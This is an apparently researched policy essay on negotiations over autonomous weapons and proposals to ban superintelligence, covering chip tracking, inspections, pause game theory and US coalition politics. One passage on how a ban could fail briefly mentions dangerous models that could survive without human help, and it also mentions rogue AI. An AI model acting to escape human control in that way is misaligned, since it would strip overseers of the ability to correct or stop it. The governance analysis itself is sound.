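An autonomous weapon chooses and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. The convention's members agreed in 2013 to discuss such weapons and held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal group of government experts then took over, and in 2023 the members told it to draft "elements of an instrument" by 2026 without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

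Campaigners also went to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Its disarmament committee approved a first resolution in November 2023 (United Nations, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2023). The full Assembly passed it with 152 votes, and a second one in 2024 with 166 (*166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*). The third, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025), passed by 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions. The most recent vote, in October 2026, had 163 in favour, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, the main alliance of campaign groups.

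These resolutions passed by large majorities, but they do not bind states and mostly ask for more discussion. Support has stopped growing, and the United States, which voted in favour in 2023 and 2024, voted against in 2025. The number of states ready to negotiate is a better measure of support. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports that this number rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week of talks in March 2026, after a group of African states joined.

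The opponents have military reasons, since a drone that can pick its own target keeps working after the enemy jams its radio link, as happens constantly in Ukraine. Russia told a UN meeting in September that autonomous weapons have great advantages and could reduce harm to civilians, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The United States argues that the existing laws of war are sufficient. Le Poidevin (2026) reports in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that the American position hardened in 2026 and that India and Turkey, like the United States, prefer guidelines to a treaty.

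### Capability or purpose

The experts spent much of their time defining an autonomous weapon. The December draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes one as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon counts even if a person set the parameters in advance or it damages only objects.

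In September 2026 the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, recorded how the group understood the final version of its definition. According to a United Nations transcript, the definition depends on what a system can do, and the group had rejected proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. If soldiers send a drone to destroy a particular column of tanks they have identified themselves, the column is a "specific group of targets", which the definition treats differently from a general category. If they tell the drone to find and attack any tank in a valley, it chooses among the members of a category and counts as autonomous.

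The laser protocol, by contrast, defined the weapons it banned by what they were "specifically designed" to do. A government can evade a test of purpose by describing a weapon as something else. A test of capability is harder to evade, but it covers many weapons that armies already own, such as air defence guns with an automatic mode. The Sanders and Casar bill also defines its precursor characteristics by capability, so it has the same disadvantage.

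The broad definition was easier to accept because the rules attached to it are weak. The December draft would forbid autonomous weapons that cannot be used in line with the laws of war, but using them is already illegal. Its more ambitious part said that states should limit where, how long and against which targets these weapons operate, and make sure people can switch them off in time.

American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day of the September session, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises a *Washington Post* investigation. They removed the requirement that the weapons be "predictable" and "reliable", the references to ethics, and a rule that humans review targets chosen by AI before an attack. The review rule would have mattered for systems already in use. IANS cites an earlier report that the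 US military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first day of its war with Iran.

The group adopted the remaining text by consensus. In den Bosch called it "a monumental result", while Austria said it was well below expectations. Turkey accepted the text only on the understanding that it created no new obligations, and added that the work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

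### "Negotiate" becomes "elaborate"

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do next. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a treaty. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 supporters. The convention has 128 members.

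That majority was not enough under the consensus rule. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night in detail. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, so his account is partisan, but it matches the news reports on the result. On Friday afternoon the text still proposed negotiating a "framework protocol". The supporters changed this to a plain protocol, then to an instrument that would presumably become a protocol, and then to one with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the text proposed negotiating an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

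The members will now spend up to two years drawing up an instrument by consensus, without having agreed whether it will bind them. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the agreement a significant achievement but also a glass half full or half empty. The new mandate is a small advance, because the previous one covered only the elements of an instrument. A diplomat quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* said a binding protocol "remains a possibility". But Russia and the United States can each still block one, and by 2028 armies will own many more of these weapons and have more to lose from a ban.

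Campaigners could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as Canada did with landmines, and Løvold says they must. They have enough supporters to do it. But landmines were an old, cheap weapon of doubtful value when Axworthy issued his invitation, while autonomous drones are new and improving quickly. Countries near Russia have just withdrawn from the landmine treaty so they can have mines again, and they would probably hesitate to give up one of the most promising new weapons.

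### A coalition of the willing on superintelligence

The British parliamentarians who signed the letter on superintelligence want a "coalition of the willing", in which some countries would agree to a ban without waiting for all the others. The landmine treaty shows that such a group can write a strong text quickly if it avoids a forum where every country has a veto. It also shows that members may destroy their own weapons and that their example can influence countries that haven't joined.

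Each mine that a member of the landmine treaty destroyed could no longer injure anyone, regardless of what Russia did. But a ban on superintelligence that covered 160 countries would achieve very little if a company in a country outside the ban built it. Most of the likely members also have no company close to building superintelligence, so they would be promising not to do something they couldn't do anyway. Britain would give up more than most because Google DeepMind is based there.

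The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is a closer precedent. Non-nuclear states negotiated it at the UN without the nuclear powers, and 122 voted for it. No country with nuclear weapons has joined, and none has dismantled a warhead because of it. Its supporters hope stigma will work over time, as it may have done with mines. That might be too slow for superintelligence, which some forecasters expect within a few years.

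A coalition on AI could have an advantage that the opponents of landmines lacked, because the most advanced AI chips depend on a few suppliers in middle-sized economies, whereas any workshop can make a mine. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and Taiwan and South Korea produce most of the advanced processors and memory. If the Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments restricted supplies together, they could slow American and Chinese developers without either country's consent.

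To do it, they would have to resist enormous pressure. Le Poidevin reports that before the September session on autonomous weapons, Washington formally approached at least six countries to win support for its position, although the text was not binding. Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, and Finland and the Baltic states, which fear Russia, recently put their security ahead of the landmine treaty.

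## Whether a superintelligence ban could be enforced

In November 2025 Scher and colleagues published the fullest plan for enforcing a ban on superintelligence. Their draft treaty would start with the United States and China, which would then bring in other countries, rather than with a coalition of the willing. The plan relies on governments being able to find and count the thousands of specialised chips needed to train a frontier model. If both countries cooperated, they could probably catch a large illegal training run today. They would have much more trouble with better algorithms, with AI that does AI research, and with a member that decided to break out of the treaty.

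### Finding the chips

The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which is no easier to test than the definitions in the American bill. But inspectors would only have to measure computation, because the treaty would treat any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

Members would have 120 days to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100 chips into facilities declared to a new international body. Large data centres could keep their locations and owners, but smaller clusters might have to move. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites with as few as 10,000 of these chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and they expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. For those, the police would have to rely on sales records, informants and reporting laws.

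The risk from a missed site depends on how much computation a dangerous model needs. By their figures, 16 H100s would take two years to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, so 1,000 would take about 12 days. That would violate the treaty, but models already in use were trained with more computation. If a dangerous model needed 1,000 times the limit, 1,000 chips would take about 32 years to train it. Training it within four months would take roughly 100,000 chips, and a site that large is hard to hide.

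New chips are easier to track than old ones, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a data centre. Taiwan's disputed status makes it hard to include in a treaty that China helps to run, but it could admit inspectors under a separate arrangement. Taiwan doesn't belong to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it admits the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors under an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

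### Watching what the chips do

Members could keep using existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish inference from forbidden training. With 2025 methods, chips exchange far more data during training than during inference, so connecting the chips with slow cables would allow inference and prevent most training. Inspectors could also measure power use, install cameras and rerun declared jobs to see whether the results matched. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

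Chips that reported on their own use would be less intrusive. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that engineers need two to five years to make such mechanisms secure against a capable state that wants to cheat without getting caught.

The draft cites a precedent for each part of the plan, though Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a precedent shows only that states can adopt a measure, not that it will work.

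| Part of the treaty | How members would check it | Precedents in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training limits | American and Chinese inspectors read the code and approve each run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | The 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests; limits on warship size in the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty |
| Consolidated chips | Registers that members update every 90 days, site visits, intelligence | The exchange of missile locations under the 1991 START treaty |
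| Tracking of new chips | Monitoring from factory to installation | Monitoring at the gates of missile factories under the INF Treaty; nuclear export controls |
| Monitored data centres | Resident inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements | More than 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites; two resident inspectors at each American nuclear power plant |
| Restricted research | Interviews, employment records, auditors, whistleblowers | American secrecy rules for nuclear research since 1946; a centre that found civilian work for Soviet weapons scientists |
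| Action against violators | Intelligence, with inspections where members allow them | The Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges around 2010; Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 |

The research rules are the hardest to verify. They would forbid work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites and on more efficient chips, while leaving fields such as medical diagnosis alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of them critical, which is few enough people to interview. But a small team trying a new approach on ordinary computers could easily escape attention. Scher and colleagues also admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

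### When a member or an outsider cheats

The draft copies the chemical weapons treaty's challenge inspections but makes them much easier to block. Every member of the executive council would have to consent to an inspection, and the council would at first consist of the United States and China, so each could veto a search of its own territory. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to rely on their own intelligence services as well. That is realistic, but if a country spotted a suspicious building by satellite and its rival vetoed an inspection, it would have to choose between accepting the rival's explanation and threatening more drastic action.

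Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage its computers or bomb its data centres. The same measures would apply to a member that cheated. Members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression. It is hard to imagine China or the United States keeping that promise after an attack on its own soil. The draft's examples of force involve Iran and Iraq, neither of which had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

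Before leaving, a member would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. This closes the gap left by the landmine treaty's exit clause. But a country leaving in order to build superintelligence would have little reason to give up its chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters. Generals on both sides would probably object, since an enemy could use the switches in a war.

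### How governments could lose the option

Barnett, who works at the same institute, lists fifteen developments that would make a ban harder or impossible. He classifies five as almost impossible to reverse, all concerning knowledge or software: better algorithms, new methods that need less computation, and the creation or release of dangerous models, including ones that can survive without human help. Nobody can make researchers forget a better algorithm, for example. Most of the political obstacles are easier to reverse, since voters can replace a government that refuses inspections.

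If a dangerous model needs 1,000 times the permitted computation and better algorithms cut that requirement threefold each year, it would fall to the limit in about 6.3 years. At Barnett's highest estimate, a sixtyfold cut each year, this would take about 1.7 years. Once the requirement reached the limit, an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could train the model in two years instead of 2,000. If restrictions on research slowed the improvement to 1.5-fold a year, the fall would take about 17 years. How long the treaty stays effective therefore depends largely on its research rules, which are the hardest part to verify.

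Enforcers could also lose control of the hardware. Smugglers move chips without leaving records, and a government that expected a ban might stockpile them. Researchers, including some at frontier companies, are publishing methods for training one model across many small sites, which would let a violator combine clusters that are each legal.

If someone trained a dangerous model despite the ban, inspectors would have to monitor inference as well, including on clusters small enough to fit in an office. Deleting the model would not reassure rivals, because developers routinely save many copies during training.

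AI models may be able to advance superintelligence by doing research sooner than the draft treaty assumes. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable of this, but METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research suggests that this has changed. A treaty signed now would probably have to restrict what existing models do as well as the training of new ones.

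Barnett recommends easier steps that would keep a ban possible. Governments could require new chips to report their location, keep chipmaking in a few countries, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. These steps make sense even for a government that wants only safety rules, not a ban, because it would need much of the same monitoring.

### Secret advances during a pause

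Detecting cheating is useful only if there is still time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how that time shrinks during a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. At first, 81 per cent of the follower's progress comes from learning from the leader, for example from its algorithms. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy as it closes the gap, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six.

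If both countries pause AI development but keep installing chips, with total computing power doubling every six months, the country that is behind will have more chips the longer it waits. If it then restarts in secret, it will catch up faster. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two, although neither country's AI has improved.

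Gan then works out when a country would gain by cheating. In the main example, an honest pause is worth 2.5 to each country, successful cheating 3.2 and an open race 1. If the leader discovers the cheating in time, it restarts and the two countries race, so each gets 1. A 32 per cent chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating, because cheating is then worth about 2.5 on average (0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2), the same as an honest pause. Keeping the chance that high takes more monitoring as the catch-up time shrinks. After 18.9 months, the monitoring costs more than either country gains from the pause.

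| Change to the main example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs a month to respond after discovering the cheating | 14.8 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

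These dates are illustrative, and Gan acknowledges that the values given to survival and control are not based on evidence. The direction of each result is more useful than the date. Governments that want a long pause should make monitoring cheaper and stop adding chips. The draft treaty lets its council cap annual chip production, which would push Gan's dates back considerably.

Another assumption of the model is that a temporary lead is decisive. In the main example, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still finish first after restarting on schedule. A country would therefore gain from cheating only if it could do something important while it was ahead.

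In Gan's underlying scenario, which draws on forecasts by the AI Futures Project, an open race has an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. At that level of risk, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than join a race, so its threat to restart the race isn't credible and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and at the usual monitoring cost the pause can hold only until month 10.4. Supporters of a ban who think a race would probably kill everyone therefore need some other way to punish cheating.

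Whether a pause reduces risk also depends on when it starts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that stops for a year while its computing power grows. The world remains exposed to the laboratory's existing model during the pause, but afterwards the laboratory spends less time in each dangerous stage. In the paper's scenario, a pause at the start of rapid progress reduces the total risk, while one that begins after about month 12.8 increases it. This result assumes that moving twice as fast is at most twice as dangerous at any moment. If speed is more dangerous than that, an early pause could also increase the total risk, because the laboratory would restart with a large stock of unused chips, which researchers call a compute overhang.

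### Deciding when to end it

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers how a treaty should end if it succeeds. None of the eight weapons and environmental agreements it examines specifies conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse because it had achieved its purpose. Their provisions on ending mostly cover what happens when a member wants to leave early.

He compares possible conditions for ending the ban by how accurately they measure the danger, how easily members can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and whether they have worked before. A fixed date is easy to verify but is a poor measure of the danger. Progress in safety research is a better measure, though experts may disagree about whether it is sufficient. A long period without AI accidents is an unreliable condition because someone who wanted to prolong the ban could cause an accident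 on purpose, and years of safety with weak models would not show that strong ones were safe.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to work out the conditions while the limits are in force. It would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members disagreed after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The organisation would be the judge that the Statement on Superintelligence lacks, but the deadline would give companies a date to prepare for and members a reason to obstruct the talks. Five years is more than three times as long as the pause holds in Gan's main example.

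His withdrawal rule is much looser than the draft treaty's. He assumes that China and the NATO countries have signed, that some outsiders can still build advanced AI, and that members cannot switch off one another's chips. Members could leave on four months' notice, so that they could respond if an outsider started building a frontier data centre. The fastest one so far took about that long to build. If no outsider could catch up, he would drop the right to withdraw.

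### Economic cost and surveillance

A ban at the draft treaty's limits would be expensive. By mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models that exceeded those limits. Investors have financed data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would hurt industry and financial markets and would mean giving up useful technology, possibly for decades.

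Supporters of a ban argue that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, and that no other industry would be allowed such a risk. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task, so most gave a lower one. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can reasonably prefer less restrictive safety rules. The proposed treaty would let current models keep running and could exempt medical tools. These allowances would preserve more of AI's benefits but make violations harder to detect.

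A government that registers chips, reads training code and tracks where researchers work could also use those powers against critics or competitors. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence, which would be a far greater threat to freedom. That is a good argument against an unregulated race, but it doesn't show that a ban is safer than a licensing law with less surveillance. The draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100s limits the intrusion somewhat, since few private individuals own more than that. The draft also requires members to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum, but those promises would be hard to enforce against a government that imprisons its critics.

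Inspections can also endanger governments. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because a state that reveals enough to prove its compliance may also reveal its weaknesses. Gan cites their work but counts only the resources that monitoring uses, so the model could understate the burden of inspecting military data centres.

### Sabotage instead of a treaty

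One alternative to a ban is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a deterrence doctrine proposed by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. Under this doctrine, states would first sabotage a threatening project with spies and cyberattacks, then strike its data centres if those failed.

Relying on sabotage has an advantage over a treaty because nobody has to sign anything. The threat of sabotage may also be more credible than Gan's threat to restart, since a country that fears a race would rather disable its rival's computers than build dangerous AI itself. But a state that relies on sabotage has to know what its rival is doing. Without agreed inspections, it might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. It also has to be willing to attack a nuclear power, and Barnett warns that leaders may be unwilling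 to commit to force.

Sabotage and a treaty overlap as approaches, because the draft treaty also authorises sabotage. The main difference from sabotage without a treaty is that members would first agree on what counts as a violation and share information about violations. That would make mistakes less likely, but it would not make attacking a large country much safer.

### Racing with China

The most common political objection is that China would not stop. *Are We Doomed to an AI Race?* quotes a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Scher and colleagues largely agree about a pause by the United States alone. They think it might gain only six months before a Chinese company caught up.

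A short pause does better in Gan's model. If the leader pauses for 12 months but continues safety research, the chance of a global catastrophe falls from 80 to 29 per cent, almost as far as in a mutual pause of the same length. If the pause lasts longer than 12 months, the follower overtakes the leader. The estimate depends on the assumption that whichever country finishes first also removes the danger from the other's AI, so it is weak support for the American bill's open-ended pause.

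The objection has less force against a ban that both countries obey. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest under certain conditions. Suppose, for illustration, that a government values winning the race at 100, a mutual halt at 50 and a catastrophe at minus 900. If its rival has stopped, building superintelligence beats halting only when the chance of catastrophe is below 5 per cent. If the rival is racing, joining in may still look sensible, because the rival could cause a catastrophe even if the government stopped. Two governments that would both prefer to stop could therefore keep racing because neither trusts the other. In that case, verification would help more than further arguments about the danger.

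### What Trump and Xi agreed

China says it favours talks with the United States on AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). At his summit with President Trump in Washington in September, President Xi Jinping said he wanted AI to remain under human control, while Trump wanted to leave American regulation "exactly where it is" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). Human control is compatible with a ban on superintelligence, but also with a Chinese programme to build it under close supervision.

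The summit produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting serious incidents. The dialogue's name is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese government calls it an "AI Dialogue" in its statement, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one. Both sides promised to discuss risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. Berkowitz notes that they did not make clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what they would have to tell each other.

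The talks between the United States and China did not produce a binding agreement on AI. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the steps mattered because working groups could stop problems from escalating. On 11 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would raise the subject again at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) that he hoped to set up the warning channel and exchange standards for testing models.

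Scher and colleagues list hotlines among the early steps towards their treaty, so the channel is a small move in that direction. It could help after an accident that both governments wanted to contain, but it would not reveal a training run that one of them was hiding.

### How superintelligence compares with the earlier cases

The table scores each technology on how easily outsiders could notice a violation, how many producers a ban would have to control, whether users have a substitute, how much armies want it, and how well the world could recover from one serious violation. The scores are rough judgements, and some, such as the one for CFC substitutes, changed over time.

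Superintelligence has few potential producers at present, as CFCs did. Its likely military value is closest to that of nuclear weapons, and research on it is almost as easy to hide as work on germs. A single violation might be as hard to reverse as the release of a mirror bacterium. Most people still consider the Non-Proliferation Treaty useful even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons outside it, but a superintelligence ban might fail with even one such exception.

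| Technology | Visibility of a violation | Producers | Substitutes | Military value | Recovery from one violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Medium for large training runs, low for research | Few | Narrower AI for many uses, none for strategic dominance | Potentially decisive | Perhaps impossible |
| Human cloning | Low before a birth | Few | Good | None | Good |
| Heritable gene editing | Low before a birth | Few | Good for most couples | None | Good |
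| Civil supersonic flight | Very high | Very few | Good | None for airliners | Good |
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Low | Few | Safer versions of most experiments | Low at the time | Uncertain at the time |
| Research on dangerous pathogens | Low | Many laboratories | Partial | Some | Poor if a virus spreads |
| Mirror life | Low | None yet | Good | Unclear | Perhaps impossible |
| Biological weapons | Low | Many possible | Other weapons | Disputed | Poor if a disease spreads |
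| Chemical weapons | Medium | Many possible | Other weapons | Moderate | Good outside the area attacked |
| Nuclear weapons | High for most tests, medium for factories | Few | None | Very high | Good after a test, very poor after a war |
| CFCs | High, after a delay | Few large firms, some small illegal ones | Good | Very low | Slow but good |
| Landmines | Low in storage, high after use | Many | Partial | Moderate | Slow, because clearance takes years |
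| Blinding lasers | Low in storage, high after use | Few | Good | Low | Good for society, none for the victims |
| Autonomous weapons | Low, because software controls the targeting | Many | Remote-controlled weapons, unless the enemy jams them | High and rising | Uncertain |

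## Whether left-right coalitions change policy

Campaigners hope an alliance running from Bernie Sanders to Steve Bannon will persuade legislators to ban superintelligence. Political scientists have found that diverse alliances can help a bill in its early stages. On AI, however, such alliances have been better at stopping laws than at passing them. In 2025, opponents from left and right kept Congress from overriding state AI laws. As of December 2026, Congress has three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which would ban superintelligence.

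### Research on unlikely allies

*When Diversity Works* (Junk, 2019) studied 122 lobbying coalitions working on 50 political issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. It compared the variety of interests in each coalition, such as business associations and charities, with the coalition's success in getting the policy it wanted. Diverse coalitions did significantly better than uniform ones on issues that attracted a lot of lobbying, but worse on issues that attracted little. Junk argues that policymakers worry more about making a decision without broad support when many groups are watching, and that outside pressure gives groups with different interests a reason to cooperate. AI now attracts a lot of lobbying, so these results favour a broad coalition.

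The best American evidence concerns congressional committees, where most bills die. In *Prioritized Interests*, Lorenz (2017) examined more than 4,700 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014 on which interest groups had taken positions. He sorted the groups into 430 industries and causes, then scored each bill by the number of industries and causes supporting it minus the number opposing it. Support from three drug companies would add one to a bill's score, while support from an insurer, a doctors' association and a patients' group would add three.

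A bill with a fairly high score was about nine percentage points more likely to get a committee's attention than one with a fairly low score. That effect is modest, because the two scores were about 18 industries and causes apart, and each additional one added roughly half a percentage point. Adding more organisations of the same kind lowered a bill's chances. Campaign contributions made no reliable difference.

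These figures can't prove that diversity caused the success, since varied groups may support a bill because it is already likely to pass. Lorenz allowed for the number of cosponsors and the amount of lobbying, among other things, but he had no good measure of how uncertain a bill's political consequences were. His study also doesn't follow bills past committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. An earlier study of more than 17,000 bills, described in Michigan State University's *Special interest groups bipartisan in Congress, MSU scholar finds*, found that interest group coalitions had little influence on what happened to a bill.

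Robin Phinney's *Strange Bedfellows* (2017), a mainly qualitative study of how groups representing poor Americans lobbied before the welfare reform of 1996, argues that these groups made up for their lack of money by working with very different partners. House Republicans wanted to deny extra benefits to mothers who had another child while on welfare. Opponents of abortion feared that this would lead to more abortions, so they joined liberal groups in opposing it. The Senate removed the provision, and the final law left the choice to the states. But the law also ended the federal guarantee of cash aid, which mattered far more to the liberal groups. Because this is a single case, it can't show how often such alliances win.

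None of these studies specifically tests alliances between left and right, and the closest result is discouraging. *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar 2021) analysed comments that groups signed jointly on nearly 350 proposed federal rules. Agencies favoured the recommendations of coalitions that included different kinds of organisation, but not those of bipartisan coalitions. However, agency officials aren't elected, so they may need bipartisan support less than members of Congress do.

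### What the allies gain and what it costs them

Lorenz gives three explanations for his results in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*. Committee chairs have little time and prefer bills that could pass, so they treat varied support as a sign that a bill has a chance. A varied coalition can also get meetings with more legislators because it has members in more districts. And it can protect politicians who break with their party. In his example, the variety of groups opposing the 2017 Republican health care bill may have protected the few Republican senators who voted against it. A conservative who supports AI rules can similarly point to Bannon when colleagues call them a left-wing idea.

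Members of a left-right coalition can agree on only a few things. The AI coalition agrees that nobody should build superintelligence yet, but its members disagree about China and about whether Congress or the president should act. Opponents of the American supersonic airliner avoided this problem because they only had to persuade Congress to stop funding it. Lorenz argues more generally that groups defending existing law have an easier task when every bill is hard to pass in Congress. Junk notes that working with unlikely partners can also hurt a group's reputation. Socialists attacked Sanders, for example, for sharing a stage with Bannon.

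### The fight over state AI laws

The AI coalition had its clearest success in opposing preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Many technology companies wanted a single national standard, but the bill offered no federal rules to replace the state ones. Senate Democrats opposed the moratorium but held only 47 of the 100 seats, counting two independents. Because a budget bill needs only a simple majority, they needed at least four Republicans to join them to remove the moratorium.

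Bannon attacked the moratorium on his podcast, Senator Josh Hawley opposed it, and 17 Republican governors asked Congress to drop it. Unions, child safety groups, consumer groups and 40 attorneys general from both parties also lobbied against it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, briefly accepted a five-year moratorium as a compromise with Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the effort to pass it in the Senate. She then abandoned the compromise and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to delete the whole clause. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it on 1 July 2025.

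That margin exaggerates the opposition. Once the compromise collapsed, the moratorium's supporters knew they would lose, and even Cruz voted to delete it. Most opponents had concerns other than superintelligence. Blackburn wanted to protect a Tennessee law against imitating musicians' voices, and the governors wanted to keep their own powers. The vote also came almost four months before the Statement on Superintelligence, so the organised movement can't take credit for it. But Bannon, Blackburn and the unions all later joined that movement in some form. The Republicans among them mattered most to the vote, because Democrats could not have won alone.

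House Republican leaders tried again to pass preemption in late 2025, this time through the annual defence bill, but gave up after members of their own party objected again. The AI provisions that passed concerned how the military and intelligence agencies use the technology, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

President Trump then acted without Congress. In an order of 11 December 2025, he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and other officials to withhold some broadband money from states whose rules they considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Still, Bannon and his allies, who had helped win a nearly unanimous Senate vote, could not stop Trump from issuing this one.

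The next attempt offered federal rules in exchange. On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required twice-yearly audits of the leading developers. It would also have suspended for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains.

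Unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who later declined to endorse the Sanders and Casar ban, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but told reporters, in an article carried by ArcaMax, that it did not justify preemption. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the legal researcher Charlie Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework proposed up to then, but thinks its preemption would have made it do more harm than good. Industry groups were also among the critics, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

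Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier AI as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan has since revised it. Her new version and the two rival proposals would all leave stronger state laws in place, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Congress has passed no law preempting state rules, so the administration still has to challenge them through lawsuits and funding conditions.

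### The November 2026 midterms

The industry prepared for the elections by funding Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts independently of candidates. It started with more than $100 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Rival networks supported candidates who wanted stricter rules.

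Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two largest networks on either side spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Of that, $21.3 million went on supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had written an AI regulation bill in the New York legislature. Bores lost in June, but he said the spending had helped to raise AI as an issue.

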